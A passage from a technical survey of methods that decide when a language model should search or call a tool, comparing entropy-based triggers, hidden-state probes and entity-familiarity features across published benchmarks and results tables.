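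Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about an answer's meaning rather than its wording. The system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups, so answers that differ only in using "Although" or "Though" don't count as disagreeing. According to *Predictive Prefetching*, the extra samples mean this takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as token entropy, which is a lot for deciding whether to run a search that takes little computation itself.

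Confident errors are harder to fix. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model wrongly named Mario Camerini as a film's director. DRAGIN assigned low uncertainty to his name but high uncertainty to "II", which the model had copied from the question. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the name would also trigger many more unnecessary searches like the one for "II".

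Sampling more answers doesn't reveal a mistake that all of them repeat. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often all the sampled answers were grouped as having the same meaning, giving a semantic entropy of zero, on questions that models had answered with false information. This happened for 39% of such questions in a set of ambiguous questions and 99% in financial summaries, the lowest and highest shares. Token probabilities helped identify some of these cases, since the typical false answer was less certain than the typical correct one on six of seven datasets. Still, between 21% and 56% of these false answers looked more certain than the median correct answer.

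*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models give false answers with high certainty even to questions they can answer correctly. It measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the probability gap between the top two candidates, and semantic entropy. Low entropy is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't need to search, even when the fact is in its parameters.

Retrieval can also come too late, because the model may already have made a mistake by the time a token looks uncertain. In *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2025) had three experts examine 100 DRAGIN runs and found that in 33% the model had written something wrong before the search. The experts also rated 95% of DRAGIN's retrievals redundant. The paper defines a redundant retrieval as one where the model could have answered correctly without it,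 but that figure is hard to believe when the models got only 15% to 17% of these questions right without retrieval. The experts may have counted any search that failed to improve the answer. The paper explicitly uses that criterion elsewhere, when it classifies 44 of 54 searches at the first token as redundant.

Li and colleagues' own method, ETC, looks at how entropy changes over three successive tokens:

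Hᵢ₊₂ − 2Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ

ETC calculates the difference between successive changes in entropy. If entropy goes from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.9, the changes are 0.1 and 0.6, so the difference is 0.5. ETC smooths this value and retrieves when its size, ignoring the sign, passes a threshold. A sudden fall in entropy can therefore trigger a search as well as a sudden rise. ETC reduced the share of late retrievals from 33% to 22%.

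Entropy also becomes harder to interpret once a search has put documents in the prompt. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) attribute this to attention heads that copy from the context. These heads support correct answers and lower the entropy, but they also seem to activate neurons that raise it. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that standard uncertainty scores may not rise when the retrieved evidence contradicts the answer. This matters for DRAGIN, which keeps scoring tokens with documents in the prompt. FLARE is less affected because it drafts each sentence without them.

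### Plain scores against purpose-built systems

DRAGIN and similar systems are complicated, and it was unclear whether they beat a simple average of token entropy. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared eight of them with 27 general-purpose uncertainty scores in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, using Llama-3.1-8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. With the general-purpose scores, the model first answers without documents, and then a small classifier trained on the score decides whether to search and answer again.

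The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the right answer, with the average numbers of model calls and searches per question in brackets. Most questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA need one fact, while those in 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA need several.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6 (1.0; 0) | 63.6 (1.0; 0) | 31.8 (1.0; 0) | 28.6 (1.0; 0) |
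| Always retrieve once | 49.6 (1.0; 1) | 61.0 (1.0; 1) | 37.4 (1.0; 1) | 41.0 (1.0; 1) |
| FLARE | 45.0 (3.1; 2.07) | 64.8 (2.1; 1.39) | 42.4 (3.9; 2.85) | 37.2 (5.1; 4.07) |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 (4.5; 2.24) | 66.6 (4.1; 2.06) | 45.6 (5.8; 2.92) | 43.0 (5.1; 2.56) |
| Mean token entropy | 49.8 (1.9; 0.88) | 65.0 (1.3; 0.30) | 37.8 (1.9; 0.93) | 41.0 (2.0; 0.99) |
| Highest token entropy | 50.6 (1.7; 0.73) | 65.0 (1.2; 0.22) | 37.6 (2.0; 0.95) | 41.4 (2.0; 0.99) |

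Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that plain uncertainty scores do better than purpose-built systems on single-fact datasets, match them on the others, and require far less compute. The strongest result for the plain scores is on TriviaQA, where using mean entropy to decide when to search led to retrieval for only 30% of questions and still beat constant retrieval by four points. DRAGIN did slightly better on TriviaQA but required much more compute.

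DRAGIN beat mean entropy by almost eight points on 2WikiMultihopQA, so it is too generous to say that the plain scores match it there. On the two harder datasets, the plain scores triggered a search for at least 93% of questions, and accuracy was nearly the same as when always retrieving once. Always retrieving once needs one model call per question, while the plain scores needed about two because the model had to answer first to produce the score.

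The study also measured how well each score predicts whether the model's answer without retrieval is correct, which is close to tool necessity as Sun and colleagues define it. Mean entropy had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.74 across the six datasets. FLARE ranged from 0.51 to 0.62 and DRAGIN from 0.46 to 0.58, which is close to guessing. On 2WikiMultihopQA, DRAGIN had the best accuracy of any method. Its advantage there probably comes from making several searches with good queries, as FLARE's did. It can't come from detecting which questions the model would get wrong, because DRAGIN's AUROC on that dataset was 0.46.

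The comparison favours the plain scores in some ways. Their classifiers learned from training questions in the same dataset, while the purpose-built systems kept their original settings. When the researchers moved the classifiers to a different dataset, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the classifiers got worse at predicting what the model could answer, and searches became more frequent. The call counts also look incomplete for scores that compare several sampled answers. One of these averages 1.6 model calls and 0.58 searches on Natural Questions, which is too few calls to include the extra samples.

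### Reruns on newer models

Min and colleagues reran FLARE and DRAGIN from the released code on models that came out later. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Model and dataset | No retrieval | One search first | FLARE | DRAGIN | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 20.1 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 32.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 22.6 | 29.7 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 35.3 |
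| OLMo-2-32B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.3 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 46.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B, HotpotQA | 22.0 | 29.5 | 28.3 | 17.7 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 26.4 | 23.0 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 21.6 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 22.2 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4.1, 2WikiMultihopQA | 54.7 | 60.0 | 49.8 | – | 64.6 |
| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | 40.1 | 38.8 | 38.7 | – | 48.2 |

A single search at the start beat both older methods in seven of the eight rows (in the last, by only 0.1 points). With GPT-4.1, FLARE did worse than no retrieval at all. Li and colleagues found similar results on Llama-3-8B, where a single search averaged 0.375 over four datasets, compared with 0.320 for DRAGIN and 0.295 for FLARE. On the older Llama-2-7B, DRAGIN scored higher than a single search, 0.307 to 0.271.

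Each group was promoting its own method, and thresholds that worked for Llama 2 may work poorly on newer models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who were not introducing a rival system, found that DRAGIN outperformed a single search on both of these datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, but they used different prompts and a more lenient test of correctness. So DRAGIN can still help on a newer model, but its advantage depends heavily on the set-up.

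Min and colleagues' QuCo-RAG decides when to search using counts from a training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens instead of the model's uncertainty. It searches when the names in a question are rare in the corpus, or when the model links two names that never occur near each other there. The corpus is OLMo-2's, but its counts also worked for the other models tested. The method can't assess claims about events later than the corpus, and two names can appear together without being related in the way the model's output states.

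Token uncertainty is a poor signal for names that are rare in the corpus. For names that occur at most ten times, FLARE and DRAGIN ran searches but were hardly more accurate than OLMo-2-7B without retrieval. They became competitive for names with 11 to 1,000 occurrences, and their accuracy fell again for more common ones. Min and colleagues suggest that the model's uncertainty is informative mainly about facts it has partly learned.

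Recent methods still use simple uncertainty triggers. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) has the model draft a whole answer and searches if the draft's likelihood is low. *L-RAG* (2026) averages entropy over the first few tokens because the entropy of any single token is too erratic. For models that reason at length before answering, *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) scores each reasoning step instead of each token. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts, it reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 71.2% with 1.8 searches per question, compared with 65.4% and 3.4 searches for the method that searches at every sentence.

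In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) check the evidence instead of the model's confidence. Their system lists the facts a question requires and lets a search agent stop only when the retrieved text supports each of them. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B stopped on its own on nearly every question, but on 51% of HotpotQA questions it stopped before the evidence passed this check. When Roh and Han made it continue, its accuracy on those questions rose from 16.2% to 32.3%.

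## Hidden-state estimates of what the model knows

FLARE and DRAGIN depend on a model's output probabilities. Other systems use the hidden states those probabilities are computed from, on the theory that they contain better evidence of whether the model knows an answer. "Knows" here means only that the model answers correctly, or does so reliably.

Estimating what a model knows from its hidden states goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic. They had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer each trivia question 30 times. They then trained an extra output, called a value head, to predict from the last token of the question how often the model would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". They fine-tuned the whole model along with the value head, so training may have created some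 of the signal, which can't happen when a probe is trained on a frozen model.

On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, it reached 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.62 on GSM8K word problems. P(IK) also depended on documents in the prompt. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

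Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models, A and B, with 12 billion parameters each and different training data. On questions that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.46 for A and 0.41 for B. On questions that only B got right, it was 0.41 for A and 0.48 for B. P(IK) therefore contains a little information about the particular model.

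### SeaKR

Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SEAKR*, measured how much a model's hidden states vary when it answers the same prompt several times. If the model has learned a fact well, its answers should agree and their hidden states should be similar. SeaKR works through a question one reasoning step at a time:

1. The model drafts the next step 20 times from the same prompt, with random sampling.
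2. SeaKR saves one hidden state from each draft, taken from the middle layer at the token that marks the end of the text. This position can attend to the whole prompt and the whole draft.
3. It combines the 20 hidden states into an uncertainty score, U.
4. If U is above a threshold δ, it runs a search. Otherwise the model continues without one.

The score uses the Gram matrix G, a table of the dot products between every pair of hidden states:

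Gᵢⱼ = hᵢ · hⱼ

U = (1/k) log det(G + αI)

Here k is the number of drafts, det is the determinant, I is the identity matrix, and α is a small positive number that keeps the determinant above zero. Yao and colleagues describe U as the determinant, but the scores they report are negative, which this determinant can't be. The scores are presumably logarithms, as in *INSIDE* (2024), the hallucination detector that SeaKR follows. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) implements the same kind of score with α = 0.001. According to the matrix written out in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025), INSIDE also subtracts from each vector the mean of its own entries. The example below omits this step.

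With two vectors, the determinant of G is |h₁|²|h₂|² − (h₁·h₂)², the squared area of the parallelogram they form. Suppose the first draft has the hidden state (1, 0), α is 0.001 and the logarithm is natural.

| Hidden state of the second draft | h₁·h₂ | det(G + αI) | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the same | 1 | 0.002 | −3.11 |
| (0.8, 0.6), similar | 0.8 | 0.362 | −0.51 |
| (0, 1), at a right angle | 0 | 1.002 | 0.00 |

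When the vectors point the same way, the parallelogram is flat and U is low. With 20 vectors, the determinant measures a squared volume instead of an area. Yao and colleagues used training questions from Natural Questions to choose a threshold of about −6. If SeaKR also uses natural logarithms and an α of 0.001, U cannot fall below −6.9, so the model answers without a search only when its 20 hidden states are nearly identical.

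One test question asks whether Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville lived longer. The model's draft gave Jodorowsky's birth date as 7 July 1929, with a U of −4.4, so SeaKR ran a search. It built the query by removing low-probability tokens from the draft, as FLARE does. It then measured U again with each of three retrieved passages in the prompt and kept the passage with the lowest score, −4.91. That passage, the search engine's second result, gave the correct date, 17 February 1929. On another question, the model's draft correctly gave 1813 as the year Argentina adopted its national anthem. U was −6.11, so SeaKR did not search.

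These are the percentages of exactly correct answers with Llama-2-7B:

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | IIRC | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 14.6 | 18.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 42.6 | 8.7 |
| FLARE | 14.3 | 14.9 | 13.6 | 25.3 | 51.5 | 19.4 |
| DRAGIN | 22.4 | 23.7 | 19.1 | 23.2 | 54.0 | 18.7 |
| SeaKR | 30.2 | 27.9 | 19.5 | 25.6 | 54.4 | 27.1 |

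SeaKR did best on every dataset in the table, but its trigger explains little of the lead. Yao and colleagues tested variants on 500 questions from each of three datasets:

| Variant | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SeaKR | 31.4 | 27.4 | 25.6 |
| Token entropy in place of hidden states | 30.0 | 26.2 | 24.8 |
| Search at every step | 29.0 | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| Search engine's top passage, no re-ranking | 29.2 | 26.2 | 24.8 |

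Deciding when to search added between 0.2 and 2.4 points over searching at every step. Hidden states beat token entropy by about one point, which could easily be chance with 500 questions. Even the SeaKR version that used token entropy scored well above DRAGIN on 2WikiMultihopQA, so most of SeaKR's lead there probably comes from its prompts and its use of the retrieved passages.

Twenty drafts per step also require a lot of computation. Yao and colleagues ran them in parallel, which kept the delay about the same as for one draft but did not reduce the computation. Like semantic entropy, U will probably miss a mistake that all the drafts repeat. *D-Score* (2026) proposes a hallucination score based on the hidden states from a single pass through the model, which avoids repeated sampling.

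### Probing-RAG and CtrlA

In *Probing-RAG*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks, called probers, to recognise wrong answers from a model's hidden states. The model first writes a short line of reasoning and an answer. Probing-RAG averages the hidden states over all those tokens at each of several layers and passes each average to a prober. The probers' combined output determines whether to search. After a search, the model answers again and the probers check the new answer.

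The training data came from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The model answered each question once with retrieved documents and once without, and the labels recorded whether each answer was correct. This gave 26,060 training examples. A prober trained on 1,000 examples did nearly as well as one trained on the full set, with an average accuracy of 34.5% compared with 35.8%.

With Gemma-2B, Probing-RAG answered 57% of 2,500 test questions without searching. It made 1,988 searches, about a fifth fewer than the 2,500 needed to search once per question. FLARE made 5,317 and DRAGIN made 13,570. Its accuracy was 35.8%, compared with 29.2% for never searching and 27.4% for always searching once. On the stricter exact-match measure, Probing-RAG led DRAGIN by only 0.4 points.

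Baek and colleagues take the 57% of questions answered without a search as a sign that the model could answer more questions from memory. But only 35.8% of all final answers were correct, so at least 37% of the answers given without a search were wrong. Probing-RAG was better than always searching once at protecting correct answers from misleading documents. Of the questions that Gemma-2B could answer without retrieval, it still got 91% to 97% right with Probing-RAG, depending on the dataset, compared with 70% to 85% when it always searched once.

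Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CtrlA*, found a confidence direction in Mistral-7B's hidden states without using labels for right and wrong answers. They gave the model the same statement under two instructions, one to pretend to be a confident person and the other an unconfident one. At each layer, they subtracted the hidden states under one instruction from those under the other, token by token. The confidence direction was the one along which these differences varied most, which they found with principal component analysis. They found an honesty direction in the same way, with instructions to be honest or dishonest.

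CtrlA steers the model by adding the honesty direction to the hidden states at every token. It uses the confidence direction only for measurement, taking the dot product of each token's hidden states with that direction and averaging over layers. If a new content word scores below a threshold, CtrlA searches and has the model rewrite that part of the answer.

| Method and model | 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match | Searches per question | HotpotQA, exact match | Searches per question |
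|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGIN, Llama-2-7B | 22.4 | 2.84 | 23.7 | 3.02 |
| CtrlA, Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 2.01 | 34.7 | 3.28 |

CtrlA reduced the number of searches on 2WikiMultihopQA but not on HotpotQA, although Liu and colleagues write that it searched less often than DRAGIN on this type of task. Some of the accuracy gain comes from the newer model. With Llama-2-7B, CtrlA scored 34.3% and 32.3% on the two datasets, still ahead of SeaKR's 30.2% and 27.9%. Honesty steering added two points on 2WikiMultihopQA.

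A direction found by asking a model to act confident may not show whether the model is right. Liu and colleagues tested this direction on 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions, and it correctly classified 47 of the answerable ones and 42 of the unanswerable ones. But questions that nobody can answer may look different from ordinary questions whose answers the model doesn't know, which are the ones a search trigger has to detect.

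### Predictions from the question alone

These three systems all wait for the model to write at least part of an answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether the question is enough. They took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, then let the model answer, and recorded whether it was right. From the TriviaQA results they computed the mean hidden state before correct answers and the mean before incorrect ones. The correctness direction is the difference between the two:

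w = μ_correct − μ_incorrect

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / |w|

where μ is the midpoint between the two means. A positive score puts a question on the "correct" side of the midpoint.

The researchers did this for six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and then applied each model's direction to other datasets without retraining. For comparison, they trained a classifier on an OpenAI model's embeddings of the question text. This classifier can learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, but it has no access to the model's hidden states. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models.

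| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the hidden-state direction for five of the six models. A good score on questions like those in the training set is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything specific to the model. The transfer results are better evidence, because the hidden-state direction beat the text classifier for every model on people, cities and simple arithmetic.

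The direction worked well on sums like "What is 5 plus 2?" but failed to transfer to GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that "factual correctness" and "arithmetic correctness" may be distinct directions, but given the result on simple sums, the failure seems to be specific to problems that take several steps. In a word problem, the model works out most of the answer after it starts writing, so the last token of the question may contain little information about mistakes it will make later.

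TriviaQA's variety probably matters too. Directions computed from narrower datasets often transferred badly, and most of them were nearly at right angles to one another. The researchers think that some reflect features of a particular dataset that happen to correlate with correct answers. TriviaQA has fewer such features because it covers many subjects. Just 160 questions were enough to find a direction that gave solid results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

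Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt required an answer. These questions had lower scores than the ones the models answered wrongly, so the direction may measure something like confidence. However, the researchers had counted "I don't know" as an incorrect answer when they computed the direction, which would help push these questions' scores lower.

Hidden states usually predicted the models' success better than the confidence scores (0 to 100%) the models gave when asked. One exception was Llama-3.3-70B on simple arithmetic, where the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 and the hidden-state direction had 0.84.

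### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The correctness direction predicts success, but it doesn't show whether or how the model uses that information. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a mechanism in Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, using sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent and is active on only some inputs.

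"Do I Know This Entity?" tested a model on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and dropped the cases in between. Across all four types, some latents were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The latents that separated the two groups best were in the middle layers.

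To test whether these latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the chat version refused some of them on the grounds that it lacked the information. Adding the direction of the "unknown" latent made it refuse nearly all of them. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, which suggests that the model normally relies on it to refuse. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist.

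The researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same strength for comparison. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so removing the direction is better evidence of how the model normally works. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The "unknown" direction also interfered with recall. Certain attention heads in the later layers copy facts from the position of a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attended less to unknown names, and adding the "unknown" direction made them attend less to known names too.

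In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a similar mechanism in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. By their account, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The name Michael Jordan therefore switches off the refusal, while an unfamiliar name leaves it on.

Lindsey and colleagues traced these connections in a simplified copy of the model and tested their hypotheses by changing features in the original. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their case studies as proof only that a mechanism exists in certain contexts. Both studies measured whether the model answered or refused. A model with a search tool could also search, and neither study shows whether the same features would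 make it do so.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Mistral 7B gave the birth year of A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, as 1892 instead of 1882. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list this among the wrong answers with the highest correctness scores. Milne is famous, so his name presumably appears many times in the model's training data, but the model hadn't learned this date reliably. A system that searched only when the score was low would have missed this error.

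Conversely, the model gave the correct birth year for the actor Jim Carter, 1948, with one of the lowest scores of any right answer, so the same system would have searched for a fact the model could already produce. The highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Models can generally produce more correct facts about famous people, so a signal that measured only fame would predict correct answers fairly well.

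Ferrando and colleagues measured their latents in the hidden state at the last token of an entity's name, which can't attend to anything after it. In "The film 12 Angry Men was directed by", the hidden state at "Men" is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the director, the year or the running time. A latent measured there can show that the model usually knows things about the film, but not whether it knows the particular fact requested. The labels have the same limit, because an entity counts as "known" if the model gets two facts right, even if it gets a third one wrong.

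Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents between the end of the question and the start of the answer. In the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, the best one separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this latent activated on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. A signal at this position can depend on what the question asks, but it could still mostly reflect how familiar the name is.

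A model can recognize a name without knowing the fact it is asked for, which could explain some confident errors. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* discusses the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name is familiar enough to suppress the model's refusal even when it lacks the requested fact. The language of the question can also matter. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post on follow-up experiments, reports that Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic.

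Models can mistake made-up names for people they recognise. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) asked models whether they recognised various public figures, and mixed in made-up names. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of the made-up names. These were written replies, not measurements of hidden states, so the models' internal features may have separated real from made-up names better than the replies did.

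A direct way to separate familiarity from knowledge would be to ask several questions about the same person, some that the model answers correctly and some that it gets wrong. The name would be equally familiar in every question, so a probe that still predicted the errors would have to be using something other than the name's familiarity.

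## Reading the need for a tool before the answer begins

The hidden-state methods above estimate whether a model can answer a factual question. The need for a tool also arises with sums, code and the later steps of a long task, and since 2025 researchers have trained probes for it directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, introduced one called MeCo. Sun and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues trained theirs on each model's own failures, and Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, followed agents through tasks with many steps. All four groups write about tool need, but their probes learned from different information:

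| Probe | Where it reads | What it learned to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| MeCo | First word of a yes-or-no reply | Which of two instructions the model received |
| Sun and colleagues | Last prompt token, all layers | Whether the model failed its one attempt without tools |
| Cheng and colleagues | One layer, one of the last 20 prompt tokens | Whether the model failed at least one of ten attempts |
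| Tatsat and Shater | Average of the last 32 tokens before each step | Whether the next step in a reference run is a tool call |

### MeCo

Like CtrlA, MeCo compares hidden states under two opposite instructions. One tells the model to imagine being an assistant with "strong meta-cognition", which knows its limits and can judge whether it needs an external tool for the user's query. The other tells it to imagine having weak meta-cognition and struggling with that judgement. Under both instructions, the model reads the same reply to the query, which a commercial model wrote and which consists of a yes or no and a short explanation. At each token of the reply, Li and colleagues subtract the hidden state under one instruction from the hidden state under the other. One reply gives dozens of these differences, so fewer than ten queries can supply 256.

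The probe is the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. Principal component analysis measures variation around the average, so it would miss an effect that is the same in every difference. Suppose the differences alternate between (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1). The first coordinate is the consistent effect of the instruction, but it never varies, so the component would point along the second. MeCo therefore flips the sign of every other difference, which makes the first coordinate alternate between 2 and −2, and the component then points along it.

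On new examples, the probes identified almost perfectly which instruction the model had received, but this accuracy doesn't measure how well they predict tool need. To predict tool need, MeCo asks the model whether it needs an external tool, and the model replies "Yes" or "No" with a brief explanation. MeCo then scores the first word of the reply with the probe from a single late layer.

Li and colleagues define a high score as a sign that the model has assessed itself accurately. This fits only one of the two replies. Among "Yes" replies, the correct ones generally scored higher than the wrong ones, but among "No" replies the correct ones scored lower. MeCo therefore uses two thresholds, fitted on labelled examples. In effect, the rule is:

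- keep a "Yes" if its score is above l_yes, and otherwise change it to "No"
- keep a "No" if its score is below l_no, and otherwise change it to "Yes"

The paper attributes the pattern to the embeddings of the two words. That could explain why "Yes" and "No" have scores in different ranges, but not why the order reverses. A simpler reading is that a higher score goes with requests the benchmark labels as needing a tool, whichever word the model writes. The score would then indicate something about whether a tool is needed, although MeCo uses it only to decide whether to trust a judgement the model has already stated.

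The table shows accuracy on Metatool, the benchmark whose labels are the same for every model, using a short prompt without examples. The middle column is a baseline that applies a threshold to P(Yes)/(P(Yes) + P(No)) instead of using hidden states.

| Model | Model's own reply | Threshold on P(Yes) | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3 | 62.7 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 68.8 | 73.7 | 79.6 |
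| Mistral-7B | 68.5 | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.8 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 77.7 | 77.1 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 86.0 | 85.0 | 86.5 |

The gain of almost 16 points for Llama-3-8B is the largest on this benchmark. MeCo added only 0.5 to 3.5 points when models had been fine-tuned on 4,000 tool-use examples from GPT-4-turbo. It also added little for Llama-3-8B (61.9% to 65.0%) when the prompt listed reasons for using tools and gave five examples. One of those examples, which come from Metatool, gives "No" as the correct answer to whether a model needs a tool for "How's the weather in London right now?" No model can answer that question reliably without looking it up, so at least some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful.

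In a separate test of retrieval, half the questions were about common facts and half about recent news. Llama-3-8B rose from 63% to 75% with a threshold on P(Yes) and to 76% with MeCo, so the hidden states added at most one point. MeCo also requires prompting the model about tools first, and Cheng and colleagues found that such prompting can change whether the model then calls one.

### Probes trained on a model's own failures

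Sun and colleagues don't ask the model anything. Their probe, a logistic regression, predicts whether the model would fail the task without tools. These are its AUROCs on the 2,250 single-step test tasks in When2Tool:

| Model | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.831 | 0.904 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.906 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.941 |
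| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.939 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.884 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.849 | 0.956 |

A probe could get some of the score in the first column by recognising only the difficulty level, because models fail hard tasks far more often than easy ones, so the level alone would put many pairs in the right order. Recognising the level doesn't help within a single level, and the scores there are mostly only a little lower. They are lowest on medium tasks for all six models, probably because labels based on one attempt are noisiest on tasks that a model only sometimes solves. Each level still mixes 15 kinds of task, and a model may nearly always fail some of them, so recognising the kind of task could still raise a probe's score.

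For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's accuracy is less impressive than its AUROC. The probe classified 84.7% of tasks correctly, but the model fails about 77% of the benchmark's test tasks, so always predicting "needs the tool" would be nearly as accurate. Qwen3-14B fails about half the tasks, so the probe's 89.2% accuracy is a much larger improvement over that baseline.

The probe doesn't depend much on how it is built:

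- **Layers.** A probe on the middle layer alone had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.92, and one on the last layer 0.86 to 0.93. Using all layers beat the better of the two by 0.02 to 0.03 for every model.
- **Training data.** With only 90 of the 900 training tasks, about six from each environment, the AUROC was already 0.81 to 0.89. With 450 it was 0.88 to 0.94.
- **Penalty on large weights.** Varying it by a factor of 100,000 changed the AUROC by at most 0.03.

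Sun and colleagues conclude from the first result that information about tool need is spread across the network. However, they tried only two single layers, and a better-chosen one might have matched the full set. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*. They rebuilt the probe for Qwen3-4B and got an AUROC of 0.880 on When2Tool, which is lower than the original 0.948 but still high. Their own probe reached 0.934 using the activations of 151 neurons, the individual units inside the multilayer perceptrons, while the rebuilt probe used 94,720 inputs. When they trained detectors for mistaken tool decisions, random sets of several thousand neurons worked almost as well as the sets they had selected. Many parts of the network therefore seem to carry much the same information.

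Sun and colleagues trained new probes on tasks that chain three dependent steps and got AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97, with the lowest for Llama-3.3-70B. They suggest that the model's labels are noisier because it calls tools too rarely on these tasks, but the labels come from runs without tools, so this can't be the reason. A shortage of data seems more likely, since the model's probe has 663,552 inputs and there were only 180 chained tasks to train on.

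The scores are also lower on ordinary questions. For Qwen3-4B, probes trained on half of each dataset had AUROCs of 0.84 on TriviaQA, 0.80 on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, 0.75 on Natural Questions and 0.64 on MuSiQue. When2Tool includes sums with 12-digit numbers and questions about events that never happened, and a model's hidden states may reflect its inability to handle those more clearly than its failure to recall a real date.

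### Sums and factual questions

Cheng and colleagues found a similar contrast with stricter labels. They trained a separate probe for each of the last 20 prompt tokens at every layer, or about 720 probes for Qwen3-8B. On arithmetic, the MCC passed 0.4 across broad regions of the middle and late layers for most of their four models. On TruthfulQA, it passed 0.4 only in small regions, mainly near the last token in the middle and late layers of the two Llama models.

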